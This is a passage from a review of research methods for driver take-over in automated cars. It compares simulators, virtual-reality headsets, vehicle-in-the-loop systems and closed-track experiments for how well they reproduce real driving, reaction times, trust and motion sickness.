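These results help explain why a moving platform is not always an improvement. Hock and colleagues report that fixed-base simulators cause more sickness than moving ones, but Kolff and colleagues cite two studies of small platforms that could move in only three ways. One found no less sickness than in a static simulator, and the other found more. Studies of larger platforms on rails found benefits, although one benefit was small.

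*The bigger the better?* (Himmels, Venrooij and colleagues, 2024) compares driving and perception in simulators of different fidelity. According to Papaioannou and Shyrokau's summary, the more advanced simulators caused less sickness on the same drive, but how much less varied between drives. This gives researchers a reason to choose a simulator to suit the experiment, since a city route full of corners may justify a large platform when a straight motorway does not.

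However, a low sickness score suggests that a simulator is realistic only when the same drive would make few people ill in a real car. If the real drive would make many people ill, a low score may mean that the platform didn't reproduce the motion responsible, as happened in Delft.

Evidence on behaviour is also mixed. *Driving simulation sickness and the sense of presence* cites research suggesting that moving platforms give more accurate results for demanding manoeuvres, such as keeping position in a sharp bend. In a 2012–2016 project, researchers at TU Darmstadt found that adding features to a simulator did not necessarily improve its validity and sometimes reduced it. Kolff and colleagues also point out that a false movement too small to matter on a modest simulator grows on a larger one that reproduces motion at closer to full strength.

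Researchers have no standard test for whether an expensive simulator is worth the money. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) reports general agreement that simulators need validating but little agreement on how to do it.

### Driving when nothing can hurt you

Even with perfect motion, a simulator would lack the risk of injury. Hock and colleagues relay a common criticism that simulators can measure what people are able to do but not what they would choose to do. They suggest that some participants may care more about losing a high score in Tetris than about taking control of a simulated car. Such people would look up later than they would in real traffic and might also accept riskier gaps when changing lanes.

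This is plausible, but direct evidence is thin. Hock and colleagues use the Tetris example to argue the point but did not measure it. Comparing a simulator with a road does not settle the question, because the motion, the picture and the danger all differ. Czaban notes in a University of Bayreuth dissertation that most validation studies have measured driving performance and that stress responses remain largely unexplored.

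Simulated take-overs affect drivers physically. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined two experiments on a moving-base simulator in which drivers took over four times per scenario. Steering and speed settled within 8 to 10 seconds, but changes in heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, lasted longer. However, an alarm and a sudden change of task can raise heart rate without causing fear, and the experiments had no real-road group for comparison.

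The crashes in the track experiment that Pipkorn re-examined show that people can also fail to respond in a real car. The absence of danger is therefore only one possible reason for late responses in a simulator.

It is unclear whether the lack of real danger in a simulator makes take-over times longer or shorter. Participants who feel safe may finish their game before taking over, which would make the times longer. But researchers often tell participants to take over at once, so they may respond faster than a driver would at the end of a long day.

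Simulators may distort trust more than reaction time. Hock and colleagues have observed that participants' trust in simulated automation recovers very quickly after a failure, but the researchers think a real failure might worry drivers for a long time. *Introducing VAMPIRE* also warns that the safety of simulators can influence measurements of trust.

Tying participants' pay to what happens in the simulator partly remedies this by giving them something to lose. Hock and colleagues recommend reducing pay for accidents and traffic violations, including those the automation causes, and rewarding performance in the non-driving task. They describe a study in which people could earn 9 euros by driving manually as fast as the rules allowed, but only 6 euros if they let a slow automated car drive. However, the result then depends on how much money the researcher assigns to a crash relative to a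 non-driving task such as Tetris, and nobody knows which ratio corresponds to real life.

### Compromises in recent take-over experiments

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested 57 drivers on a fixed-base simulator. At the start of each session, the car drove itself on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task. After 30 to 60 seconds, the driver heard three beeps and saw a written message to take over, because a collision blocked the road 7 seconds ahead. The driver had to change lanes to avoid it and then hand control back to the car. Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and different versions of the memory task.

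The short sessions let researchers collect a lot of data before participants get tired or sick, but they leave no time for participants to get used to being driven or to become carsick. In Delft, the simulator and the road began to differ only after about a quarter of an hour. After the first few sessions, participants could guess that a take-over request would come within a minute and that there would be a crash ahead. Liang and colleagues varied the order of the nine conditions, which spreads the effect of practice evenly and keeps comparisons fair. It does not remove the speed-up after the first take-over that Zhang and colleagues found.

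To reduce sickness, they issued requests only on straight roads, but drivers may respond differently on curves. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which drivers responded quickly to urgent warnings on straight roads, but on curves responded more slowly to urgent warnings than to non-urgent ones. A warning designed from straight-road results alone could therefore work badly on curves.

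In one of two experiments, Gomaa and colleagues gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. About a minute before each request, the experimenter told the participant to start a non-driving task, which may have warned anyone who noticed the pattern. There was also no hazard. If nobody took over before the countdown ended, the car stopped driving itself, and some participants waited until the last moment. The 12-second condition therefore shows how people use spare time when waiting carries no risk, but is less informative about how they would use it with an obstacle in view.

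In the second experiment, 29 people encountered crashes, roadworks and police operations, with 7 seconds' warning. If they failed to respond, the car braked for them. This experiment comes closer to an emergency, but the hazards came at nearly fixed intervals and each drive lasted only about seven minutes. The participants were also young, averaging 25 years of age in the first experiment and 27 in the second.

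### What only a simulator offers

In return for these compromises, researchers can stage the same emergency for every driver. Liang and colleagues put exactly 0, 10 or 20 vehicles on each kilometre of road and placed the crash 7 seconds ahead every time. They recorded 513 take-overs and could use 466 of them. If heavier traffic delays drivers' reactions by a few tenths of a second, an experiment like this is much more likely to detect it than the Dutch road study, which had eight participants.

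Measurement is also easier in a simulator. The computer that draws the traffic holds the position of every vehicle, so it can calculate how close the driver came to a collision without any sensors on the road. The Croma in Valencia logs pedal force, steering torque and position in the lane ten times a second. Liang and colleagues added glasses with cameras that recorded eye movements 200 times a second, which let them time separately when drivers pressed the take-over button, looked at the road and took their first deliberate action. Drivers who had been more alert to their surroundings pressed the button and looked up sooner, but the time to the first deliberate action depended more on whether drivers felt they had capacity to spare.

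Gomaa and colleagues recorded brain activity with 24 electrodes during the time-budget experiment. That would be difficult in a moving car, where vibration and head movements disturb the signal.

Simulators also let researchers study systems that nobody has built. Gomaa and colleagues want to develop a car that adjusts the timing and position of its warnings to the driver's state and surroundings. They could test the parts separately, by drawing a warning in the driver's line of sight or showing it on a tablet beside the wheel. Dols and colleagues designed their simulator to switch the automation on and off along 30 kilometres of simulated rural road, at the points where a real car's automation would do so. Researchers can then change how often it disengages and see how drivers cope.

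This freedom makes it easy to study a car that engineers cannot yet build. De Winter and colleagues doubt that real sensors can reliably give 7 seconds' warning at motorway speed, but a simulated car can do so every time. An experiment with such a car can show how much warning drivers need, but not whether a real car could provide it.

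## Virtual cars and virtual traffic

A virtual-reality headset can replace a simulator's screens, and it can also be worn in a moving car. Researchers use headsets in three ways. In a laboratory, the participant sits in a fixed seat, and both the car and the traffic are virtual. On the road, the participant rides as a passenger in a real car while seeing a virtual version of the journey. In a vehicle-in-the-loop study, the participant drives a real car on an empty surface among virtual traffic.

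### A headset in the laboratory

A laboratory headset study essentially uses a fixed-base simulator with a different display. The equipment is cheap, and participants can look over a shoulder or into a mirror and see what they would expect.

*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) reports 304 take-overs by 104 people. In about half, the car requested a take-over because of an obstacle, such as a broken-down vehicle, and the driver pulled a trigger behind the steering wheel and changed lanes. In the rest, drivers took control whenever they liked. The researchers varied the weather, the daylight, the amount of traffic and whether the driver had a non-driving task. Each person faced only a few of the sixteen combinations, chosen at random.

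Drivers took 2.63 seconds on average to respond to a request to take control. Because the drivers knew the procedure beforehand, Ansar and Farooq estimated how long a surprised driver would take by multiplying the average by 1.35, a correction from earlier work on road design. They classed every response slower than the resulting 3.55 seconds as unsafe. By this standard, drivers who had experienced a transfer of control before did better, and drivers who were multitasking in the rain did worse.

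However, the 3.55-second limit has no connection to the obstacle, so a driver who takes 3.6 seconds may avoid it easily while one who takes 3 seconds may hit it. Ansar and Farooq also excluded from this analysis the take-overs that ended in a crash, although those were the clearest cases of an unsafe response. Their results are therefore better evidence about what makes drivers slow to take over than about what makes them crash.

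The average of 2.63 seconds is close to the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' collection, but the similarity doesn't validate the headset. The two averages cover different tasks and endpoints, and Ansar and Farooq had no comparison group that used a screen or a real car.

### How vehicle-in-the-loop works

Vehicle-in-the-loop combines a real car with virtual traffic. The car's motion is real, so it isn't limited by the range of a simulator's motion platform. Because the traffic is virtual, a car can brake hard just ahead of the participant without any risk of a collision, which a test track with real traffic can't offer. Thomas Bock developed the method at Audi. Berg (2014), in *Das Vehicle in the Loop*, a doctoral thesis from the Bundeswehr University Munich, describes a later version and tests how people drive in it.

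The system has to track where the car is and where the driver is looking. Sensors in the car measure its acceleration and rotation many times a second, and a computer adds up these changes to get its position. Small errors accumulate, so a satellite receiver, corrected by a ground station at a known location, keeps the position accurate to within centimetres. Behind the driver, an optical tracker follows reflective markers on the headset to measure which way the head is pointing.

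The software then places a virtual car at the matching point in a virtual world, calculates the view from a point between the participant's eyes and sends the picture to the headset. It also controls the other traffic. For example, it can make the car ahead brake when the participant reaches a certain spot.

Head-tracking errors displace distant virtual objects more than near ones. If the tracker misjudges the direction of the head by an angle ε, an object at distance *d* appears about *d* tan ε to one side of its correct position. With an error of one degree, a car 50 metres ahead shifts by about 0.9 metres. Bock's version had a see-through display that drew virtual cars over the real road, so drivers could see such errors as cars in the wrong place. Drivers also had trouble seeing the virtual cars in bright light.

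Berg used an opaque headset instead. This makes the whole scene virtual, so everything in it shifts together and a car no longer slides out of its lane. But the driver can't see the real track, the dashboard or their own hands, and Berg writes that the display gives a feeling of flying over the road.

The picture also lagged behind the driver's head. The software took 60 milliseconds to show a change, and the head tracker added more delay. When a driver turns their head at 100 degrees per second, the software's delay alone puts the picture 6 degrees behind. Berg's participants noticed the lag and avoided moving their heads. In a study of whether drivers check their mirrors, the lag would have affected the results as much as the drivers' own habits. Berg later added rotation sensors and a prediction of the head's movement, which reduced the lag considerably.

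Participants can drive on a virtual road only where there is drivable real ground beneath it, although the scenery around it can be anything. Berg's software also treated the ground as flat. Someone in the passenger seat has to watch the real track and take the wheel if the image fails.

Long drives are difficult too. Berg's participants mostly drove along one straight at 40 to 60 km/h, then turned round. A take-over study might include half an hour of automated driving before the first take-over request, which at 120 km/h would cover 60 kilometres. A circuit would make this possible, but the virtual motorway would have to bend wherever the circuit does.

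### The same drivers in real and virtual traffic

Berg tested whether people drive normally in this set-up by having 44 people drive the same manoeuvres behind a real car and behind a virtual one. They drove once in real traffic and twice with the headset, in random order. Two stopped because they felt sick, leaving 42 for the analysis. The automation was off throughout.

| Manoeuvre | Measure | Real car ahead | Virtual car ahead |
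|---|---|---|---|
| Following at a steady speed, with instructions to keep 15 m | Average gap | 18 m | 17 m |
| Car ahead speeds up gently | Time until the driver adjusted the accelerator | 1.09 s | 2.38 s |
| Car ahead slows gently, without brake lights | Time until the driver braked | 1.17 s | 2.74 s |

Drivers took more than twice as long to react to gentle changes in speed when they wore the headset. The 60-millisecond software delay accounts for only about 4 percent of the 1.57-second difference in the last row. Timing errors may account for a little more, because Berg read the start of the real car's slowdown from markers hidden beside the road, while the software logged the start of the virtual car's slowdown exactly.

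The headset's low resolution is a plausible cause. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 15 metres ahead and starts slowing at 1 m/s², as in this manoeuvre. After one second, it is half a metre closer and looks about 14 minutes of arc wider (a minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree). The human eye can resolve about one minute of arc, but each pixel in Berg's headset covered 3.6, so the car had grown by only about four pixels. Yet when Berg repeated the manoeuvre with a headset almost twice as sharp, drivers did not brake significantly sooner, so the cause remains uncertain.

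Some measures matched much better. The largest steering angle during overtaking was practically the same in both settings, and so was the peak brake pressure when drivers stopped behind a car waiting at a junction. With the headset, though, they started braking for that car earlier and stopped further behind it.

Berg concluded that vehicle-in-the-loop lacks absolute validity overall but has relative validity for reaction times and brake pressure, because the manoeuvres ranked in the same order in both settings. For reaction times, this is an easy test to pass, because he compared two manoeuvres, and in almost any setting people should respond sooner to firm braking with brake lights than to a gentle slowdown without them.

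With the headset, drivers braked harder than in reality after the gentle slowdown but less hard after the firm one, so a single correction factor would not fix the brake-pressure measurements. According to Berg, a later study with a smaller headset found relative validity for steering in critical situations with crossing traffic. Such steering is closer to what a driver has to do after a late take-over request.

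### How dangerous a gap feels

UR:BAN, a German research project on safety in city traffic, needed to decide where to test assistance systems that brake or steer by themselves. It ran five experiments that compared up to four settings: a fixed-base simulator, a moving-base simulator, a car on a test track and vehicle-in-the-loop. Participants judged how critical gaps to the car ahead, gaps to the side and decelerations were.

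Purucker, Rüger and colleagues report the study of following distances in *Comparing the Perception of Critical Longitudinal Distances*. The experiment used all of these settings except the fixed-base simulator. Each setting had its own group of 30 people, and the groups' average ages were 29 to 30. Participants followed a car at 50 km/h with a gap of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds (roughly 10, 21 or 31 metres). Sounds and visual cues helped them reach the right gap. They then held it without help for at least two seconds, pressed a key and rated the situation from 0 (imperceptible) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating of 7 or more meant they would not accept the situation in real traffic.

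Drivers found shorter gaps more critical in every setting. Between a quarter and a half of them rated the 0.75-second gap as dangerous, while most found the longer gaps harmless or only unpleasant. Purucker and colleagues take this to confirm the relative validity of both the moving-base simulator and vehicle-in-the-loop. However, their statistical model estimates a single effect of gap size for all three settings, so it does not test whether the effect differs between them. The ordering of the gaps is convincing, but it is less clear that an extra half second reassures drivers equally in each setting.

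Vehicle-in-the-loop did not show absolute validity. At the same measured gap, people rated the situation as clearly more critical there than in the moving-base simulator. Based on the model's coefficients, the difference was equivalent to shortening the gap by about 0.35 seconds, or nearly 5 metres at that speed. Ratings on the track tended to be the lowest, but their difference from those in the moving-base simulator was not statistically significant.

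The vehicle-in-the-loop group gave the highest ratings, even though they felt all the motion of a real car. Purucker and colleagues suggest that gaps may feel more critical in virtual settings because drivers get less visual information and feel less motion. For the vehicle-in-the-loop group, at least, the limited visual information is the more likely cause. This also fits Berg's finding that drivers braked earlier for the virtual car at the junction.

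If researchers use such ratings to decide which situations drivers will tolerate, their limits will be too cautious. In studies that measure driving, participants may keep larger gaps or brake earlier than in real traffic, which would make an assistance system look safer than it is. Purucker and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people again judged similar situations, both ahead and to the side, as more critical in a simulator than on a track.

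### Weight, narrow view and sickness

The headset in Berg's first experiment showed about 100 of the roughly 200 degrees that someone with normal vision sees from side to side. It weighed 1.3 kilograms, and many participants complained that it was heavy and the image was blurred. Participants' sickness scores averaged about 36 on a questionnaire with a maximum of 235, two to three times the reference values from flight simulators. However, those values came from trainees who were probably used to simulators, and the summer heat in the car may have contributed to the higher scores.

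Berg compared this headset with a lighter, sharper one that had a field of view of only 40 degrees. Forty-eight people drove with the large headset, the small one, and the small one showing both eyes the same picture, on three days at least two weeks apart. With the small headset, they reacted no later to a car that pulled out from a side road, and sooner when the car ahead braked firmly. Berg suspects that drivers concentrate on the middle of the picture and do not use the extra width. This result may not apply to tasks that require drivers to look around, such as changing lanes after a take-over.

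Overall sickness scores did not differ significantly between the headsets, but they were much lower on the second and third days than on the first. A practice session on an earlier day would therefore probably help more than a different headset of that generation, though it would also make participants less surprised by later staged events. Berg excluded people who wear glasses because glasses fit badly under the headset. That would be a serious restriction in a study of older drivers.

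### A virtual ride on a real road

Researchers who want real motion but have no empty track can put a participant wearing a virtual-reality headset in the passenger seat of an ordinary car. Zou, O'Hern and colleagues tested this in *On-road Virtual Reality Autonomous Vehicle (VRAV) Simulator*, using a quiet one-kilometre road beside their campus in Australia. A partition hid the driver. In the headset, participants saw themselves in the driver's seat of a car that drove itself along a virtual copy of the road. When the real car went over a speed hump, the virtual car did too.

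The same 28 people also made the journey without the headset and experienced the virtual drive twice in a laboratory, once with a headset and once on three screens. This design separates the effect of the headset from the effect of being on the road.

| Average rating | Road, no headset | Road, headset | Laboratory, headset | Laboratory, screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of physical space (out of 5) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
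| How natural it seemed (out of 5) | 4.55 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Realism compared with the real world (out of 10) | Not asked | 7.29 | 7.46 | 4.96 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 12.2 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Sickness score | 4.1 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 5.9 |

Wearing the headset in a moving car on the road, rather than in a laboratory, improved participants' sense of physical space and made the experience seem more natural. But people rated the virtual drive about as realistic in the laboratory as on the road, so a researcher who only wants participants to find the scene believable could save the cost of the car.

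Headsets increased sickness. The scores were lower on the road than in the laboratory, as one would expect if real motion reduces the conflict between what people see and what they feel. But they varied widely between people, and the significant effect that Zou and colleagues report is that of the headset. They also excluded anyone with a history of motion sickness, so a more typical group would probably have felt worse. (The scores are not comparable with Berg's, because the two studies scaled the questionnaire differently.)

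These are all impressions, and nobody in the experiment had to drive. A steering wheel in front of the passenger would have blocked the airbag, so Zou and colleagues left it out to comply with local law and ethics rules. Earlier systems of this kind gave the passenger a wheel and pedals, but these did not control the car directly, so the hidden driver has to copy what the participant does. Any delay would distort the seconds that a take-over study measures.

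### From driving to taking over

Vehicle-in-the-loop is most useful for studying how people brake and steer when the forces are large and a real hazard would be too dangerous. Berg describes an early experiment in which drivers turned their heads towards virtual roadside signs while following a virtual car, which sometimes then braked at 9 m/s², close to the limit of what tyres can do. Reaction time increased by about 20 milliseconds for every degree the head was turned from the road, which adds 0.9 seconds at 45 degrees. Berg says nobody has checked this figure against real driving. The slow reactions in his own experiment are a reason to distrust the absolute times, but the increase with head angle may be more reliable.

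Another team used the method to test headlights that would light up an escape route before a collision. They could run the night-time experiment by day, without building the headlights. Drivers reacted sooner and braked harder than with ordinary lights. A simulator could also have shown the lights, but drivers would not have felt the full force of their braking.

Take-overs are harder to study this way. In the experiments by Berg and by Purucker and colleagues, participants were already driving when they had to react or judge a gap. Before a take-over, either working automation or a second person with controls has to drive the real car. The participant also needs a non-driving task, which would have to be virtual or rely on hearing alone, because someone in an opaque headset can't see a phone. They also can't see the button that switches the automation off.

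A camera on the headset could solve part of this problem. Berg built a prototype that showed drivers a live picture of the real cabin and their own hands, with the virtual road in place of the windscreen. Experts who tried it found it promising but not ready for use with participants.

Others have continued to use such mixed-reality displays. In *Driver behavior in mixed and virtual reality*, Blissing, Bruzelius and Eriksson report that all but one participant completed a driving task, and suggest that virtual driving could complement simulators. Volvo's mixed-reality system for developing automated driving works in a laboratory or on a test track, according to Butcher (2020) in *Volvo mixes VR and haptic feedback for high-level simulation*.

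Berg's drivers reacted about 1.6 seconds later to a gently slowing virtual car than to a real one. That is nearly as large as the 1.7-second difference between urgent and non-urgent take-overs in Zhang and colleagues' collection, so an uncorrected headset effect could easily be mistaken for a finding about drivers. Better displays may well shorten the delays Berg found, but researchers still need to measure this, ideally by having the same drivers take over in real and virtual traffic.

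## What closed-track tests add and where they stop

On a closed track, drivers see the road directly and feel a real car move, which avoids the coarse image of a headset and the missing forces of a simulator. However, the hazard has to look solid enough to make drivers swerve, yet be harmless if they hit it.

### Staging a hazard

Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology ran a series of experiments on AstaZero, a test track outside Gothenburg. The participant's car follows another Volvo along a two-lane rural road at up to 70 km/h. A robot controls the lead car, which keeps to a programmed path and speed. In the lane ahead stands an inflatable "balloon" car or a stuffed rubbish bag, and the approach goes like this:

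1. About 11 seconds (206 metres) before the obstacle, the road passes over a crest and the participant can briefly see it.
2. At about 8 seconds, the road straightens and the lead car blocks the view.
3. At about 3 seconds (60 metres), the lead car swerves out of the lane and reveals the obstacle. The participant has to steer or brake, because the automation will not.

The person in the back seat who acts as the automation is also the safety driver. A test leader also sits in the back and asks the participant questions during or after the drive.

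The robot makes the event repeatable, but less so than in a simulator. Pipkorn and colleagues had to drop eight of the 56 people in their take-over experiment because data were missing or the participant had not kept the set distance behind the lead car. A driver who follows from farther back has more time when the lead car swerves, so their result can't be compared with the others.

Closed-track tests give participants a real car, with real motion and steering resistance, but not real traffic. The robot car was the only other vehicle on the track, and in one experiment the researchers asked participants to stay close behind it so that "imaginary" cars could not cut in. The danger is only partly real, since participants may guess that a carmaker would not let them drive into anything solid. With two staff members in the back, they may also be less willing to doze or slouch than they would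 be alone.

### Half an hour of assisted driving, then an obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) first reported the experiments in which 28 percent of drivers hit the obstacle. It covered 106 drivers in three track experiments. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues re-examined the videos of 76 of these drivers and timed what each one did in the last seconds.

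All 76 participants learned before the drive that the assisted system had limits, 16 from written instructions and 60 from classroom training. The instructions included examples of situations the driver would have to handle, such as an object in the lane. If a participant looked away for too long or too often, the car displayed a reminder. According to *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, the reminders kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

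Twenty-one drivers still crashed. Keeping their hands on the wheel did not help, as 9 of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could take them off. The kind of obstacle also made little difference. Eight of 30 drivers hit the balloon car and 13 of 46 hit the bag, so drivers were not simply accepting a collision with something soft.

The drivers who crashed had noticed the obstacle. Nearly everyone had their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, and half of all drivers had shown surprise in their expression or posture more than 7 seconds before reaching it. But about a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

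The groups differed most clearly in trust. After the event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the automation to handle it. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Half of the low-trust drivers had begun to steer by 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, the difference is about 16 metres.

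People rated their trust after they knew how the event had ended, which makes the result harder to interpret. Someone who has just driven into a balloon car without steering has a good reason to say they trusted the system. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes. Even among the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 25 avoided the obstacle.

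The researchers suggest that drivers differed in what they predicted. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows in the driver's eye, and a driver who expects the car to act tolerates more growth before responding. This fits the late steering, but the researchers proposed it to explain their results and did not measure what drivers were predicting.

Assistance has delayed drivers in a simulator as well as on the track. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people made their first relevant manoeuvre later with an assisted system than when they drove by hand.

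### A roadwork zone after a short and a long rest

Simulator studies of conditionally automated driving had found that people who take over from automation react later and swerve harder than people who were driving all along. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effects on a closed track in *Automation Aftereffects*. Seventeen people steered through a simulated roadwork zone of twelve cones, which came into view when the car ahead changed lanes. They passed it twice while driving manually, the first time for practice, then once after 4.5 minutes and once after 14 minutes of automated driving, in either order. While the car drove itself, they played a game on a tablet. The take-over request came 9 to 11 seconds before they reached the first cone, and 5 to 7 seconds before the cones came into view.

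| Average | Driving by hand | After 4.5 minutes of automation | After 14 minutes of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from request to switching the automation off | – | 2.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Time left before the first cone when steering began | 3.0 s | 3.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Top speed near the cones | 65 km/h | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

Nobody hit a cone, and drivers began to steer slightly earlier after automation than when driving by hand, whereas simulator studies had found a delay. They cornered about 1.2 times as hard after automation, compared with 1.7 to 3 times in simulator studies. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest this was because the car slowed while drivers felt for the pedals, so they sped up to catch the lead car and entered the zone faster.

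After the 14-minute rest, drivers took longer to switch off the automation mainly because four of the 17 let go of the two steering-wheel buttons too soon and had to try again. Nobody made that mistake after 4.5 minutes. Without those four, the average time falls to 3.1 seconds, close to the average after the shorter rest. A half-forgotten procedure is therefore a more likely explanation than drowsiness. Fourteen minutes is also short compared with the 50 minutes and one hour used in the two simulator studies that found worse driving after longer automation.

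The design also made good results likely. Everyone had practised the zone, and the manual drive always came before the automated ones. When people took over from automation, they were steering through the cones for the third or fourth time, and this practice may have hidden some of the harm automation does.

### The preparation-time argument

Pipkorn thinks much of the harm attributed to automation in simulator studies may come from how researchers time the experiment. In the typical study, the request to take over and the hazard appear at the same moment. People driving by hand can respond at once, but people using automation must first put down the tablet, find the wheel and look up. This delay counts against them even if they are thinking clearly.

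Suppose a driver needs *P* seconds to get ready, and the hazard comes into view *L* seconds after the request. A driver who has to be ready before responding will respond max(0, *P* − *L*) seconds later than someone who was already driving. This delay is the full *P* seconds if the hazard appears with the request, and zero if it appears at least *P* seconds afterward.

A driver who starts late also has to steer more sharply. To move a car sideways by a distance *y* in *t* seconds, steering one way for half the time and back for the other half, the driver needs a sideways acceleration of 4*y*/*t*². A 3-metre shift needs 1.3 m/s² with 3 seconds left and 5.3 m/s² with 1.5 seconds left. A harsh swerve after a take-over may therefore be due only to the late start, and not to automation having made the driver worse at steering.

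The delays in simulators are large enough for this to matter. In the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with a 7-second time budget began to steer 1.47 seconds later than drivers without automation, and accelerations were two to three times as high. Someone who would have had 5 seconds for the manoeuvre and starts 1.47 seconds late needs about twice the acceleration. (This is a rough guide, since drivers seldom use all the time they have.)

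Late requests are still unsafe despite this argument, because if a real car detects a hazard only when the driver could see it too, its driver will lose the same seconds. The argument does affect the choice of remedy, because an earlier request gives drivers time to prepare but might not help a driver who is slow to understand the traffic even with both hands on the wheel.

It also doesn't explain the crashes in assisted driving. Drivers who already had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the obstacle needed almost no preparation, yet they crashed about as often as the others.

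### Giving drivers time to prepare

Pipkorn and colleagues designed their take-over experiment to give drivers time to prepare before the balloon car came into full view, about 3 seconds before they would reach it. A request 9 seconds ahead left about 6 seconds to prepare, and a request 18 seconds ahead left about 15. On average, drivers switched off the automation after 4.4 and 5.0 seconds respectively, so by the formula the average driver should have lost nothing. The comparison group used adaptive cruise control and steered throughout.

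| | Cruise control | Request 9 s ahead | Request 18 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Reported seeing the obstacle before the lead car swerved | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Average delay between the swerve and the driver's steering | 0.47 s | 0.75 s | 0.65 s |
| Average time left to the obstacle when steering began | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Average peak sideways acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
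| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction nearly holds. Drivers with the early request were the first to steer around the obstacle, and they did so most gently. The researchers credit this to precautionary braking. (One passage of their results assigns most of the early braking to the 9-second group, but the speed recordings show the 18-second group slowing down, so the labels in that passage are probably the wrong way round.)

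With the late request, drivers responded to the swerve 0.28 seconds later than the cruise-control group, a much shorter delay than the 1.47 seconds in the simulator. Some delay probably remained because drivers take longer to settle their gaze on the road than to get their hands ready. On average, these drivers settled their gaze 5.7 seconds after the request, just before the lead car swerved, and some were still looking elsewhere when it did. If *P* includes the time until the driver is watching the road steadily, 6 seconds of warning is barely enough for the average driver and too little for a slow one.

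Luck also helps explain why no one crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues write that the three slowest drivers all happened to be in the 18-second group, and would probably have responded too late or even crashed if they had received the late request.

The obstacle was also fairly easy to spot for someone watching the road. All 15 drivers in the cruise-control comparison group said they had noticed it before the lead car swerved, so it hardly surprised them. That makes it more impressive that the automated groups came so close to matching their performance, but it also makes the experiment weak evidence about hazards that appear without warning.

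### Setting or protocol?

The track experiments differed from the usual simulator study in much more than the setting, so the setting may not fully explain why automation looks harmful in simulators and nearly harmless in real cars. In the roadwork study, Pipkorn and colleagues lean toward that explanation, saying that the simulators themselves probably caused the larger effects to be overestimated.

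| | Typical simulator study | Roadwork experiment | Take-over experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 120 km/h | Up to 70 km/h | Up to 70 km/h |
| Time budget | 7 s or less | 9–11 s | 9 or 18 s |
| Full view of the hazard | Together with the request | 5–7 s after the request | About 6 or 15 s after the request |
| How the driver ends the automation | By steering or braking | By holding two buttons | By holding two buttons |
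| Comparison | Driving by hand, if any | Driving by hand | Cruise control |
| Practice with the hazard | Varies | Yes | No |

Any of the differences in the first three rows could explain milder effects, even if real motion and real risk played no part. In her thesis, Pipkorn acknowledges that she cannot separate the effect of the longer time budget from that of the earlier request, and proposes running exactly the same set-up in a simulator and on a track.

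Researchers could test half of the argument without a track, by using a single simulator with the time budget fixed at 9 seconds. They would vary only the moment the hazard becomes visible, either with the request or 6 seconds after it. If the late, harsh swerves disappeared when the hazard appeared 6 seconds after the request, timing alone could explain them, but if they remained, the setting or the driver's state of mind would become a more likely explanation.

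The track series gives stronger evidence when its experiments are compared with each other. The assisted-driving and take-over experiments used the same road and almost the same event, but 21 of 76 drivers crashed in the assisted-driving experiment and none of 48 did in the take-over experiment. Because both ran on a track, a difference between track and simulator cannot explain this result. A much better explanation is the difference in what the car left the driver to do.

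The earlier request also requires a very capable car. At 70 km/h, a car travels 175 metres in 9 seconds and 350 metres in 18 seconds, and the lead car hid the obstacle for part of that distance. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that cars could send one another warnings of such hazards by radio. Pipkorn argues that carmakers should not offer anything more advanced than assisted driving until cars can give this much warning.

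### Urgent requests in a car that really drives itself

*Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track* (Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the simulator protocol because its requests were more urgent. It used working automation instead of a hidden driver. Each of the 22 participants responded to four critical requests while either reading on a handheld device or doing an auditory task.

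People reacted significantly faster than in published simulator studies, and the type of task hardly affected their reaction times. However, after reading on the handheld device, they controlled the car worse and more of the situations became dangerous. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest that future studies focus more on how people drive after taking over than on how fast they react.

The comparison between the two tasks is more reliable than the comparison with simulators, because it comes from a single experiment. The simulator comparison sets 22 people on one track against participants in other studies, who had different cars, tasks and instructions. Real risk may well have made people faster, as Wintersberger and colleagues expected it might, but any of these differences could also have done so.

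### When the car fails without a word

Tracks are most useful for events that would be unethical to stage in traffic, such as the silent failures that de Winter and colleagues want researchers to study. The German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden staged one at the Lausitzring, a racetrack and test site in eastern Germany. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes the results.

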